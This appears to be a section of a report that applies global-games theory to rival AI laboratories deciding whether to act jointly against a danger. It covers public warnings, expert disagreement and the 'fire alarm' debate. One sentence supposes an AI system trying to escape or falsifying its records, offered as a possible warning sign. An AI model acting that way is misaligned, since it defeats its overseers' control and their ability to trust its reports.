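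With more than two unequal rivals, the formula is no longer enough to determine the cutoff. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that only one outcome remains as the errors shrink toward zero, for any number of players and choices. However, which outcome remains may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed. In that case, an analyst with only a rough idea of how often laboratories misjudge danger could not calculate the cutoff with much confidence.

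### When many actors must join

Some measures work only if a minimum number of actors take part. Morris and Shin analysed such a threshold in currency crises, where a government abandons a fixed exchange rate if enough speculators attack it. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) gives a simpler version that also covers bank runs, debt crises and revolts. Neither model is about AI, but in this report's terms, each of many actors chooses whether to act, and the action succeeds if the share acting reaches h, the hardness of the task. An actor that joins gains 1 − c if the action succeeds and loses c if it fails. An actor that continues instead of joining gets 0 either way, so an actor joins if it thinks the chance of success is at least c.

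If everyone knows that h is between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria, one in which all act and succeed and one in which none act. Now suppose each actor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of h and acts when that estimate is below a cutoff. An actor whose estimate is at the cutoff does not know how it ranks among the others, so it considers every share of actors acting, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. *Global Games I* (Oyama, 2023) derives this uniform belief step by step. The actor therefore puts the chance that the share reaches h at 1 − h. It joins if 1 − h is at least c, so when the errors are tiny, the action succeeds if h is below 1 − c.

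If c = 0.4, the action succeeds when it needs less than 60% of the actors. If it needs 70%, it fails, even though every actor would gain 0.6 if all of them joined. Participation falls sharply near the threshold. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 90% of actors join at a hardness of 0.55, but only 23% join at 0.65, and each of those loses 0.4 because the action fails.

The belief about rank also applies to a handful of companies. With five, a company at the cutoff considers it equally likely that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the others will join. If the measure needs four participants, including that company, it succeeds in two of those five cases, so joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than 40% of what success is worth. If the measure needs all five, the limit is 20%. With ten companies that must all take part, it is 10%. A complete halt may require every company to join,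 but success must then be worth much more relative to the cost of joining.

However, the number of rivals does not matter by itself. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, each additional participant raises the payoff by the same small amount, and the cutoff is the same with two players as with a very large number.

The threshold model assumes that an actor that stays out of a successful action gets nothing, but a company that stayed out of a successful AI slowdown would still escape the catastrophe. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), which models uprisings, divides the value of success into a part that everyone receives and a part reserved for participants. Only the reserved part gives anyone a reason to join. If it were half of the total and c were still 0.4, an actor would need an 80% chance of success to join, and the action would succeed only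 if h were below 0.2. The threshold model's estimates are therefore too optimistic unless participants gain something that others do not, such as access to shared safety research.

Protecting each actor separately can also make joint success less likely. Morris and Shin give the example of investors deciding whether to extend a loan, who can take collateral if they refuse. More valuable collateral gives each investor more if the project fails, but it also makes investors more likely to refuse, so the project fails more often. When the collateral is initially worth little, raising its value makes the loan worth less overall. By analogy, a company that protected only itself against a rogue AI might become less willing to join a shared shutdown.

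### If no danger is great enough to act alone

The elimination argument works only if a laboratory with extremely weak or extremely strong evidence of a threat would make the same choice whatever its rival did. This is easy to accept for extremely weak evidence, since no one would shut down a plainly harmless system. Many people would doubt it for extremely strong evidence, because a laboratory might think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, however alarming its evidence.

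Morris and Shin reply that the extremes only have to be possible, not likely, and that they influence behaviour however small the errors in the signals are. Even if Alder has a signal of 6 and is nearly certain that the stakes are below 10, it matters that Birch would act alone on a signal above 10. This makes Alder act at 9, which makes Birch act at 8, and so on. Morris and Shin note that van Damme compared this with Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which a small doubt about the other side has large consequences.

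This reply does not help if no evidence would make a rival act alone. Bueno de Mesquita models that case. Even his most discontented citizen would stay at home if certain that the uprising would fail, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. When people have enough reason to expect wide support, there are also two equilibria in which those whose discontent exceeds a finite cutoff take part. The one with the higher cutoff is unstable, because slightly more participation than expected would draw in more people and slightly less would drive them away. That leaves two plausible outcomes for the same level of discontent, and he argues that a society's culture and history determine which one occurs.

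Only half of the elimination argument would apply to Alder and Birch. Reasoning up from 0 would still lead each to continue at any signal below 5, but there would be no corresponding reasoning down from 10. Above 5, joint action would be possible but not assured, and the even-odds cutoff would be the weakest evidence at which it could happen.

Models of AI differ on whether the upper extreme exists, where the risk is high enough that a player holds back whatever its rival does. In the idealised race experiment, this happens once the risk passes 92%, which would take extraordinary evidence to establish. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can protect itself by pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and will respond. That guarantee strengthens the case for pausing earlier in the race. In Tan's model of a shared catastrophe, no danger is great enough to make a player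 hold back alone. The upper extreme is also more realistic for some precautions than others. It is clearly realistic for admitting outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else, but much more doubtful for a complete halt.

After a failed attempt, there may no longer be anyone who would join another whatever the others did. Angeletos and colleagues model actors who can try repeatedly. On the first attempt, some actors may have such encouraging signals that they would join even if they expected no one else to. If the attempt fails, everyone learns that the task is harder than a certain level, and each actor's willingness to join then depends on what the others do. From then on, an equilibrium with no further attempts always exists. Another attempt becomes possible only if actors receive enough new private evidence, and even then it may not happen. If the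 first attempt was the largest that the evidence could support, waiting doesn't help without new evidence. A coalition that tried to halt AI development and failed might find it harder to assemble a second time, even if the danger had not changed.

### Whether real decision-makers reason in so many steps

A company's board would probably not work through ten rounds of reasoning about what its rival thinks it thinks, and better evidence increases the number of rounds needed. With a standard deviation of 1, five rounds after the first are enough to bring the upper limit down from 10 to about 6. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 42. More precise signals make it less likely that a rival's signal lies far from one's own, so each round lowers the limit by less.

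Morris and Shin answer that players can reach the same decision by a much simpler procedure. A player estimates the stakes, assumes that the share of other players who act is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and makes the best choice on that assumption. The assumption is wrong for most signals, since a laboratory with very strong evidence should expect the other to act. But the mistake doesn't change the decision, because such a laboratory acts anyway. Morris and Shin offer the procedure as a way for economists to find the outcome and do not claim that it describes how people think.

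Researchers who study limited reasoning usually make a similar assumption, that the simplest strategic player expects the other to choose at random (Heifetz and Kets 2018, *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*). In the baseline game, that player acts above a cutoff of 5. A player who thinks one step further expects the rival to use that cutoff and so uses it too, and further steps of reasoning don't change it. In *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, Kneeland (2016) found that models of this type also produce cutoffs, and that they fit the main laboratory results better than equilibrium does.

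The result changes in the case Heifetz and Kets consider, where a player with limited reasoning forms a view of the stakes but thinks the opponent might do anything. At intermediate stakes, such a player could defend either choice. So could a player who thinks the opponent is like this, a player who thinks the opponent thinks this of them, and so on. Even if Alder and Birch both reason without limit, both choices can be defensible again if Alder suspects that Birch suspects, and so on through many steps, that one of them has limited reasoning. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to doubts so distant that they amount to an "extremely remote rumor" of limited reasoning.

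This is a serious objection to treating 5 as the only possible answer. It implies that joint action at stakes of 4 could be a stable outcome if both laboratories had another reason to expect it, such as a history of cooperation. But it does not show that they would reach that outcome, and it gives no reason to expect joint action without such a history.

Supporters of the theory have tried to identify which beliefs it needs. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, trace the single outcome to rank beliefs, which are beliefs about whether one is more or less optimistic than the other player. These only need to be approximately common knowledge. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) adapts the argument to large groups, where the important players are those who think they are near the middle. Rank beliefs are easier to investigate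 than an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. One could ask a laboratory's managers whether they think they are more worried than their competitors, and whether the competitors would agree.

An analyst who doubts that rivals reason very far can also stop the elimination early. After three rounds with a standard deviation of 1, a laboratory acts if its signal is above 7.55 and continues if it is below 2.45, and the theory makes no prediction in between. With a standard deviation of 0.1, three rounds give a prediction only for signals above about 9.5 or below about 0.5.

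## Adding a public warning

Suppose a government institute tests a widely used AI model and issues a public warning with an estimate of the stakes. Alder learns something from the estimate about the danger and also about Birch's beliefs, because Birch has taken the same number into account. Morris and Shin worked out how such a public signal changes the cutoff in an investment game whose payoffs match those of Alder and Birch when there is no temptation.

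### The equation for the cutoff

The formulas are simpler in units of k. If k is 10, stakes of 4 become 0.4, and the cutoff without a public warning is 0.5. Let y be the institute's published reading and α its precision. Let x be Alder's private signal and β its precision. Alder's best estimate of the stakes gives each source a weight in proportion to its precision:

(αy + βx)/(α + β).

Birch likewise combines y with its own private signal. Suppose Birch acts when its estimate is above κ, and Alder's estimate is exactly κ. If Alder acts, it expects to gain κ, minus 1 if Birch continues. So κ can be an equilibrium cutoff only if it equals the probability that Birch continues.

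That probability depends on Alder's guess about Birch's private signal. Alder expects the signal to equal κ, its own estimate of the stakes. The guess may be wrong because Alder has misjudged the stakes (variance 1/(α + β)) or because Birch's test has its own error (variance 1/β).

Birch's estimate also depends on y. If y is below κ, it pulls Birch's estimate down, so Birch acts only if its private signal is above κ + (α/β)(κ − y). That is (α/β)(κ − y) more than Alder expects the signal to be. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of Alder's guess gives √γ(κ − y), where

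γ = α²(α + β)/(β(α + 2β)).

The cutoff therefore solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

The number γ measures how much the public reading affects what each laboratory expects of the other. It rises with the precision of the public reading and falls with the precision of the private signals. Without public information, γ is zero, so κ = Φ(0) = 0.5, which is the even-odds rule again.

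### A moderately precise warning

On the scale where k is 10, the error in each private signal again has a standard deviation of 1. If the error in the public reading has a standard deviation of about 2.7, γ is 1. The reading is much less reliable than either laboratory's own test and gets only 12% of the weight in each laboratory's estimate, but it still moves the cutoff a long way. In units of k, readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give cutoffs of about 0.69, 0.50 and 0.31. The table shows the same results on the original scale.

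| Public reading | Estimate needed to act | Private signal needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Most of this change comes from what the laboratories expect of each other. Suppose that Alder's estimate of the danger, after taking everything into account, is 4 whether the public reading was 8 or 2. If the reading was 8, Alder is 87% confident that Birch will act, so it acts. If the reading was 2, its confidence is below 1%, so it continues.

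An accurate public reading can therefore make joint action less likely. If the true stakes are 4 and the institute publishes 4, the chance that each laboratory acts falls from 16% to 3%. Both would gain from joint action at stakes of 4, but the reading makes each more certain that the other's estimate is too low. If the true stakes are 6, an accurate reading instead raises the chance that both laboratories act from 71% to 94%.

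Morris and Shin measure this influence with what they call the publicity multiplier. When the public reading is 5, raising it by 1 lets a laboratory act on a private signal 0.89 lower. If the reading affected only the laboratory's estimate, the difference would be 0.14. The multiplier is the ratio of the two, about 6.5. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising as evidence that publicity has a value of its own. Advertisers selling things that people prefer to buy when others do, such as Macintosh computers and beer, paid more per viewer to reach this very large audience, while sellers of batteries did not.

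If public and private evidence both improve in a way that keeps γ constant, the public reading eventually has almost no weight in anyone's estimate, but its effect on the cutoff remains. However, a large gap between the public reading and the private signals becomes very unlikely, so this extreme case matters less in practice than the 12% example.

### When a warning allows two outcomes

A more precise public warning can bring back the problem that private signals had solved, because the equation for the cutoff may then have several solutions. If the cutoff rises slightly, a laboratory at the new cutoff has a higher estimate of the stakes, which favours acting. But its estimate is also higher relative to the public reading, so it is more likely to be the more alarmed of the two laboratories, and it becomes less confident that the other will act.

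This confidence falls fastest when the cutoff equals the public reading, at a rate of √γ/√(2π) per unit rise in the cutoff. If γ is at most 2π (about 6.3), the rate never exceeds 1, so the higher stakes make up for the lost confidence and only one cutoff is possible. If γ is greater than 2π, the lost confidence can outweigh the higher stakes, and some public readings allow three cutoffs.

When γ is 16 and y is 0.5, the solutions are about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97, or 0.3, 5 and 9.7 on the original scale. The middle one is unstable, because if Alder expected Birch's cutoff to be slightly below 5, it would choose an even lower one. In one of the two stable outcomes, both laboratories act on almost any evidence of danger. In the other, both continue unless their evidence is overwhelming. Each outcome is an equilibrium because each laboratory expects the other to respond to the warning in the same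 way.

The next table shows how the range of readings with two stable outcomes grows as the public warning becomes more precise. The error in each private signal still has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the public error | γ | Readings that allow two stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 | none |
| 1.7 | about 6.3 | none |
| 1.4 | 16 | 4.1 to 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.1 to 7.9 |
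| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0 to 10 |

Greater precision can therefore make a warning less certain to trigger joint action. When γ, the warning's precision, is 16, a reading of 6 leaves only one cutoff, about 0.1, so joint action is almost assured. When γ is 100, the same reading also allows an equilibrium in which both laboratories continue. A very precise warning makes joint action possible at lower stakes than before, but each laboratory still needs a reason to expect the other to act. Disagreement among experts would reduce γ.

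Better science in general has a similar effect. Dividing the errors in public and private evidence by three multiplies both precisions, and γ, by nine. A γ of 1 becomes 9, which is large enough to allow two outcomes. Hellwig (2000), in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, found that several equilibria survive as the errors vanish, provided some valuable public information exists. He was arguing against Morris and Shin's earlier claim that small doubts lead to a single outcome.

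The result depends on how fast the errors in the public and private signals shrink. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) finds that, as all signals become more precise, the equilibria approach those of common knowledge if the variance of the public signal falls at more than half the rate of the private variance. So if the private variance falls by a factor of 100, the public variance has to fall by more than a factor of about ten. An analyst who wants to use the single cutoff should therefore check how precise the public evidence is, as well as whether the laboratories have private doubts.

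### Seeing what rivals are doing

So far each laboratory has had to infer the other's choice from evidence about the danger, but sometimes rivals can observe each other more directly. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, study people who see a queue forming outside a bank before it opens and can still join or leave it. Each person has a private, imperfect signal of how far the queue is above or below the size needed to make the bank fail.

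Several equilibria are possible if the precision of this signal is above 2π, which corresponds to an error with a standard deviation below about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means that everyone joins. Even a rough view of the queue is therefore enough. People who see others join or leave the queue do the same. Unlike precise private evidence about the bank's reserves, precise private evidence about the queue does not lead to a single outcome.

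The result applies to choices that people can still reverse. In earlier models, people saw past attempts or the irreversible moves of others. These served as additional evidence about the underlying situation, so precise private observations still produced a single outcome. By analogy, a company that permanently deletes a model gives its rivals evidence about the danger. A company that is visibly preparing to pause, but could change its mind, also gives them something to coordinate on. Grafenhofer and Kuhle mention the nonbinding letters of intent that investors sign before a large project. Similar letters might let AI companies see who was ready to act before anyone risked acting alone, but if few companies signed, everyone could equally decide to continue.

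*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) reviews earlier work which found that public evidence about actions also allows several outcomes. Some of that work concerns stock prices, which combine traders' private information into a number that everyone can see. More precise private evidence then makes the public evidence more precise too, and coordination on either outcome becomes possible again. If insiders at AI companies traded on what they knew about a danger, a share price could have the same effect.

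### Why almost common knowledge may not be enough

Alder and Birch might try confirming everything to each other in private instead of using a public warning. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that this can fail no matter how many confirmations the players exchange. His example is easy to adapt to AI companies.

Suppose a system is either harmless, with probability 0.51, or dangerous, with probability 0.49 and stakes of 4. The probabilities are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the system is harmless, acting is a mistake whatever the other laboratory does. Only Alder finds out which is true. If the system is dangerous, Alder's computer automatically sends Birch a message. Birch's computer automatically confirms it, Alder's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange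 ends when one does.

If Birch receives nothing, the system is almost certainly harmless, so Birch continues. If the system is dangerous and Alder has sent a message but received no reply, either the message or Birch's reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.3%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. Alder is therefore less than 50% confident that Birch knows about the danger. At stakes of 4, Alder needs 60% confidence to act, so it continues.

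Birch can work this out. If it has received one message and replied but heard nothing more, it thinks its reply probably got lost. In that case Alder is continuing, so Birch continues too. The same reasoning applies after two messages or 200. When the system is dangerous, there is a 99% chance that both laboratories know it, yet they never act.

This conclusion depends on the stakes. If the stakes were 6, each laboratory would need only 40% confidence, and in one equilibrium Alder would act whenever it found danger and Birch whenever it received a message. The electronic mail game is therefore most discouraging when the stakes are below half of k, where private evidence also fails to produce joint action. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic message timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. The extension to larger groups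 suggests that a round of bilateral talks may not replace a meeting of all the companies.

Real managers would probably act after a few confirmations, but the example shows that counting levels of knowledge is a poor way to judge whether rivals are ready to act. Monderer and Samet proposed a better measure, common p-belief, which Morris and Shin apply to global games. Something is common p-belief if everyone thinks its probability is at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. This is close to common knowledge when p is 1, while lower values allow for doubt at every level.

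Each laboratory needs a minimum confidence that the other will act before it will act itself. Without temptation, this minimum is 1 − θ/k. If the payoffs with stakes θ are common p-belief and p is at least the minimum, there is an equilibrium in which both laboratories act.

A broadcast can achieve this even if it is as unreliable as the messages. Suppose the institute announces that the stakes are 4, and each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of missing the announcement. If both hear it, each is 99% confident that the other heard it, 99% confident that the other is 99% confident of the same, and so on. The danger is then common 99% belief, far above the 60% required. In the chain of messages, a laboratory waiting for a reply is always less than 50% confident that its last message arrived.

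Private signals have the same weakness as the messages. Morris and Shin show that in the game with private signals alone, no level of danger is common p-belief for any p above one half. If the signals' errors have a standard deviation of only 0.06 and both signals are 4, each laboratory is at least 99% sure that the stakes are above 2, at least 99% sure that the other is this sure, and so on through ten levels. Both still continue, because this confidence does not extend to every higher level.

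Common p-belief makes joint action possible, but both laboratories may still continue. An analyst can use the concept to reject plans that could not work. If Alder would need 60% confidence in Birch and doubts that Birch's board saw the warning, making sure the board has seen it may be more useful than better evidence about the model.

### The cost of a public mistake

Because public evidence has so much influence, errors in it can do more harm than errors in private evidence. In the example with γ at 1, suppose the true stakes are 8 but the institute publishes a falsely reassuring reading of 2. Without the reading, both laboratories would almost certainly have acted. With it, there is a 46% chance that both act and a 44% chance that only one does. A false alarm also does harm. If the true stakes are 2 and the institute publishes 8, there is again a 44% chance that only one laboratory acts.

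The best-known analysis of this problem is by Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*. In their model many people each choose a number. They want it to be close to the true state of the economy and also close to the numbers that others choose. A parameter r between 0 and 1 measures how much they care about the others. Each person gives the public signal a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − r)),

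which is higher than the α/(α + β) that would give the most accurate estimate. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, the public signal gets 80% of the weight instead of 50%. Nobody is being irrational. The public signal is simply a better guide to what other people will choose.

Morris and Shin assume that social welfare depends only on how close the choices are to the truth. Under that assumption, more precise public information makes society worse off if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). They also warn that people who expect to follow public information have less reason to gather their own. AI companies could therefore spend less on private safety tests once an official warning system exists. Statistical agencies face a related choice about when to publish. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were unsettling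 financial markets.

Commentators took the result as an argument for official secrecy. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the condition rarely holds. Its right-hand side is never more than one eighth, so greater public precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. At r = 0.75, the value most favourable to secrecy, the average squared error of people's choices rises by a third as the public signal improves from useless to one eighth as precise as a private signal. The error then falls, returning to its starting level when the public signal is half as precise as a private one. When the two are equally precise, the error is 32% lower than with no public signal. Svensson adds that central banks put far more resources into forecasting than any private firm, so their information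 is unlikely to be less than one eighth as precise.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. However, they noted that the precision needed to justify publishing anything is (2r − 1)β, which approaches the private precision, β, when people care mostly about matching each other. They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share a source of error. In that example, publishing the more precise of two estimates can leave society worse off, because its error is correlated with the errors people already make.

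The shared error may be the more serious concern for AI. An institute has no obvious advantage over a leading laboratory in testing that laboratory's own models, so Svensson's comparison with central banks may not apply. If the institute and the laboratories all use the same tests, a flaw in those tests would mislead them all.

The original model also fits AI rivals poorly because it gives coordination no value to society. In the model, one person's gain from matching the others is someone else's loss, whereas Alder and Birch both gain when they act together. Morris and colleagues say that models in which coordination has social value lead to different conclusions about publishing information. This strengthens the case for a public warning, although the false readings above show that its accuracy still matters.

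### Whether AI could have a fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that AI will never have an adequate public warning. He begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted.

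Yudkowsky argues that people do not want to look frightened, so they act calm while checking how others react, and everyone else looks calm for the same reason. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem by creating common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable.

He argues that no advance in AI will do the same for artificial general intelligence, because people will always be able to explain the advance away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. He thinks experts will go on disagreeing until very near the end, and that those who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait too long.

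The results for Alder and Birch support part of this argument, because they show that a weak public reading with an agreed meaning can change behaviour more than strong private evidence. But the theory cannot confirm Yudkowsky's claim that such a sign will never appear, which is a prediction about how people will interpret events. He is also writing about signs that general intelligence is near. Evidence that a particular system has tried to escape or falsified its records might be harder to explain away.

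Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, doubts that even fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She argues that an alarm can hardly create common knowledge that it is time to leave, since everyone knows that people often ignore alarms. She suggests that an alarm may help in a simpler way, by giving cautious people objective evidence to point to if others mock them.

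Grace also denies that people need a single decisive event before they respond to danger. Societies usually respond as evidence builds up, people discuss it at length, and a few accept the embarrassment of speaking early. She agrees that fear of embarrassment slows this process, but would rather look for ways to reduce that fear than wait for an alarm.

Her objection to common knowledge is sound, but it matters less if we replace common knowledge with common p-belief. If people respond to an alarm 80% of the time, and everyone knows this, that may be enough for an action that requires 60% confidence. Her account of gradual change also fits the global game when the stakes are above half of k, because private evidence alone can then lead both laboratories to act. Below that level, Yudkowsky's concern is stronger, because the laboratories could each become certain of the danger and still continue.

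Both writers are mainly concerned with embarrassment, which is only part of what a company risks by acting alone. An alarm that made caution respectable would reduce that part of k, but not the lead that Alder could lose to Birch. To make Alder act, the alarm might therefore also have to raise Alder's confidence that Birch would respond.

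## Adding disagreement among experts and between rivals

Yudkowsky expects experts to keep disagreeing about AI until very near the end. How much disagreement would hinder joint action depends on who disagrees and about what. Experts who contradict each other make a public warning less precise. Alder and Birch may each believe that the other takes the danger less seriously, or neither laboratory may know how far to trust the experts.

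### When the experts disagree

Suppose the government institute publishes the average estimate of nine experts. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 8.1 and the errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 2.7, the same as in the earlier example. If the experts differ more, so that each error has a standard deviation of 14, the standard deviation of the error in the average rises to about 4.7, and the public reading has a third of its former precision. The table shows what the equation for the cutoff gives in each case when the error in each private signal has a standard deviation of 1.

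| Public reading | Standard deviation of its error | Estimate needed to act | Private signal needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Disagreement moves every cutoff towards 5, its value without a public reading. If the true stakes are 4 and the institute publishes 8, disagreement lowers the chance that each laboratory acts from 94% to 35%. But it weakens reassuring messages just as much, so stirring up a dispute among experts who were about to publish a 2 would make joint action more likely.

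The results are similar when all the evidence is much poorer. If β is 1.5k and α falls from 1.5k to 0.5k, the cutoff rises from about 0.31 to 0.46 at a reading of 0.8 and falls from about 0.69 to 0.54 at a reading of 0.2.

Disagreement can also make the outcome easier to predict. If the error in the public reading has a standard deviation of 1.4, a reading of 5.5 allows two stable outcomes. Cutting the precision of that reading to a third leaves only one, with a cutoff of about 4.5.

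However, disagreement among experts is a poor guide to the precision of their average. If the errors of the original nine experts had a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they relied on the same tests, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of 5.0 instead of 2.7. Their estimates would also be closer together, because a shared error does not make them differ.

### When each rival thinks the other is less alarmed

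Under a common prior and without a public warning, a laboratory at the cutoff thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's signal is higher than its own. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2008) drops the common prior and lets this probability, q, take any value. The paper is about investors, but its payoff table is the same as the one for Alder and Birch without temptation, with k set at 1.

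Suppose both laboratories use the same cutoff, and Alder's signal is exactly at it. Birch acts only if its signal is higher, and Alder gives that a probability of q. If Alder acts, it expects to gain the stakes minus k(1 − q). This is zero at the cutoff, so

cutoff = k(1 − q).

With k at 10, the cutoff is 7 when q is 0.3, 5 when q is 0.5 and 3 when q is 0.7, even though nobody's evidence about the danger has changed. With temptation, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of (1 − q)k + qt.

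If both laboratories set q at 0.3, each believes that it is usually the more alarmed of the two. They can't both be right, so this cannot happen under a common prior. A public warning also works by changing this probability. After the more precise reading of 8, a laboratory at the cutoff of 3.1 thinks there is a 69% chance that the other is more alarmed. Izmalkov and Yildiz show that beliefs about the rival can have the same effect without a warning.

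Better private tests make such beliefs matter more. Suppose each laboratory thinks the other's readings of the danger are 0.5 too low. If the private errors have a standard deviation of 1, q is about 36% and the cutoff is 6.4. If better tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, q falls almost to zero and the cutoff rises almost to 10, because chance errors are then very unlikely to put the other laboratory's reading above one's own. A suspected error can therefore prevent nearly all joint action even when it is too small to affect either laboratory's view of the danger.

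q also doesn't depend on thinking the rival is biased. Alder may expect Birch to be slightly less alarmed than itself three times out of four and much more alarmed the rest of the time, so that on average it expects Birch's reading to equal its own. But q is still 0.25, and the cutoff is 7.5. Asking Alder's managers for their best guess of Birch's estimate would not reveal this. Izmalkov and Yildiz would instead ask them how likely Birch is to be more worried than Alder.

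An open difference of opinion can do much less harm than mutual suspicion. Suppose both laboratories agree that Birch's readings come out 0.5 lower than Alder's, and disagree only about whose are right. With a standard deviation of 1, the cutoffs are about 5.2 for Alder and 4.8 for Birch. Because each laboratory allows for the known difference, it hardly affects what either expects the other to do. A worried company and a sceptical one may therefore coordinate more easily than two worried companies that each think the other is complacent.

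The same effect appears in larger groups, where each actor's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is that enough others are more willing to join than it is. In the earlier threshold model with c = 0.4, the action succeeded if it needed less than 60% of the actors to join. If each actor thinks the others' estimates are half a standard deviation less encouraging than its own, the action succeeds only if it needs less than about 40%.

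Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies a large population whose members openly hold different starting beliefs about how hard the task is. Let α be the precision of each person's starting belief, β the precision of the private signals, and m the standard deviation of the starting beliefs across the population. Only one equilibrium exists, whatever the other parameters, if

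β/α² + m² ≥ 1/(2π).

On a scale where hardness runs from 0 to 1, a value of m above about 0.4 is always enough to leave a single equilibrium. If α is 4 and β is 1, there may be several equilibria when everyone starts from the same belief, but an m of about 0.31 leaves only one. Kuhle attributes multiple outcomes to moderates, who would join or stay out depending on what they expect others to do, and a polarised population has few of them. But the single outcome can still be failure, and the result is for a large population, while there are only a handful of AI companies.

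### Why talking may not produce agreement

Alder and Birch could try to settle their differences by comparing estimates. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if their information is quite different.

His example is a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise to 1/2. If each had seen several tosses without knowing how many the other had seen, they might have to keep exchanging revised figures until the figures matched.

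The proof starts with the set of possibilities that remain open once we allow for what Alder thinks Birch may think, what Birch thinks Alder may think, and so on. If Alder's probability of danger is common knowledge, Alder would give the same figure whichever of its possible findings in this set had occurred, so that figure is also the probability of danger across the whole set. The same is true of Birch's figure. Under a common prior the set has only one probability of danger, so the two figures must be equal.

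Rivals can know each other's figures and still disagree. To adapt another of Aumann's examples, suppose there are four equally likely situations, and a system is dangerous in situations 1 and 4. Alder can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Birch can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, Alder puts the chance of danger at 1/2 and Birch at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Birch cannot rule out situation 3, in which Alder would not know whether Birch's figure was 1/3 or 1. The figures are therefore not common knowledge, and the difference can persist.

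AI rivals may not meet either condition. Their probabilities become common knowledge only if they trust what they tell each other, and they may not, because a company may gain if its competitor slows down. They may also lack a common prior. John Harsanyi had argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann granted that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing. He thought they might suspect each other of systematic errors, and he reported Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. Alder's managers could easily believe that a competitor with a profitable product to protect is doing this.

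### When nobody knows how reliable the experts are

Experts on nuclear accidents or hurricanes have records that outsiders can check. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so Alder and Birch may not know how precise a public reading is. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, Ui (2024) analyses players who know only that the quality of their information lies within some range. These players judge each choice by its worst expected result over that range.

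One of Ui's examples shows how this can prevent joint action. In an AI version of it, many companies decide whether to join a measure that works only if the danger is real and more than two thirds of them join. The probability that the danger is real is one half. A company that joins gains 2 if the measure works and loses 1 if it doesn't. Each company runs a test that is right with some unknown probability between 50% and 100%. A company whose test shows no danger fears that the test is perfect, so it stays out. A company whose test shows danger fears that the tests are worthless, in which case half of the others have seen no danger and will stay out, so it stays out too. If everyone knew that the tests were worthless, there would also be an equilibrium in which all the companies joined.

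Now suppose Alder and Birch know only that the error in the public reading has a standard deviation between 2.7 and 4.7. In the baseline table, continuing always has a payoff of 0, so only acting has a worst case. After a reading of 8, the worst case is that the experts are unreliable, and each laboratory needs a private signal of at least 4.4 to act. After a reading of 2, the worst case is that the experts are reliable, and each needs at least 7.5. Doubt about the experts' reliability therefore weakens the effect of alarming readings but not reassuring ones, whereas open disagreement between experts weakens both.

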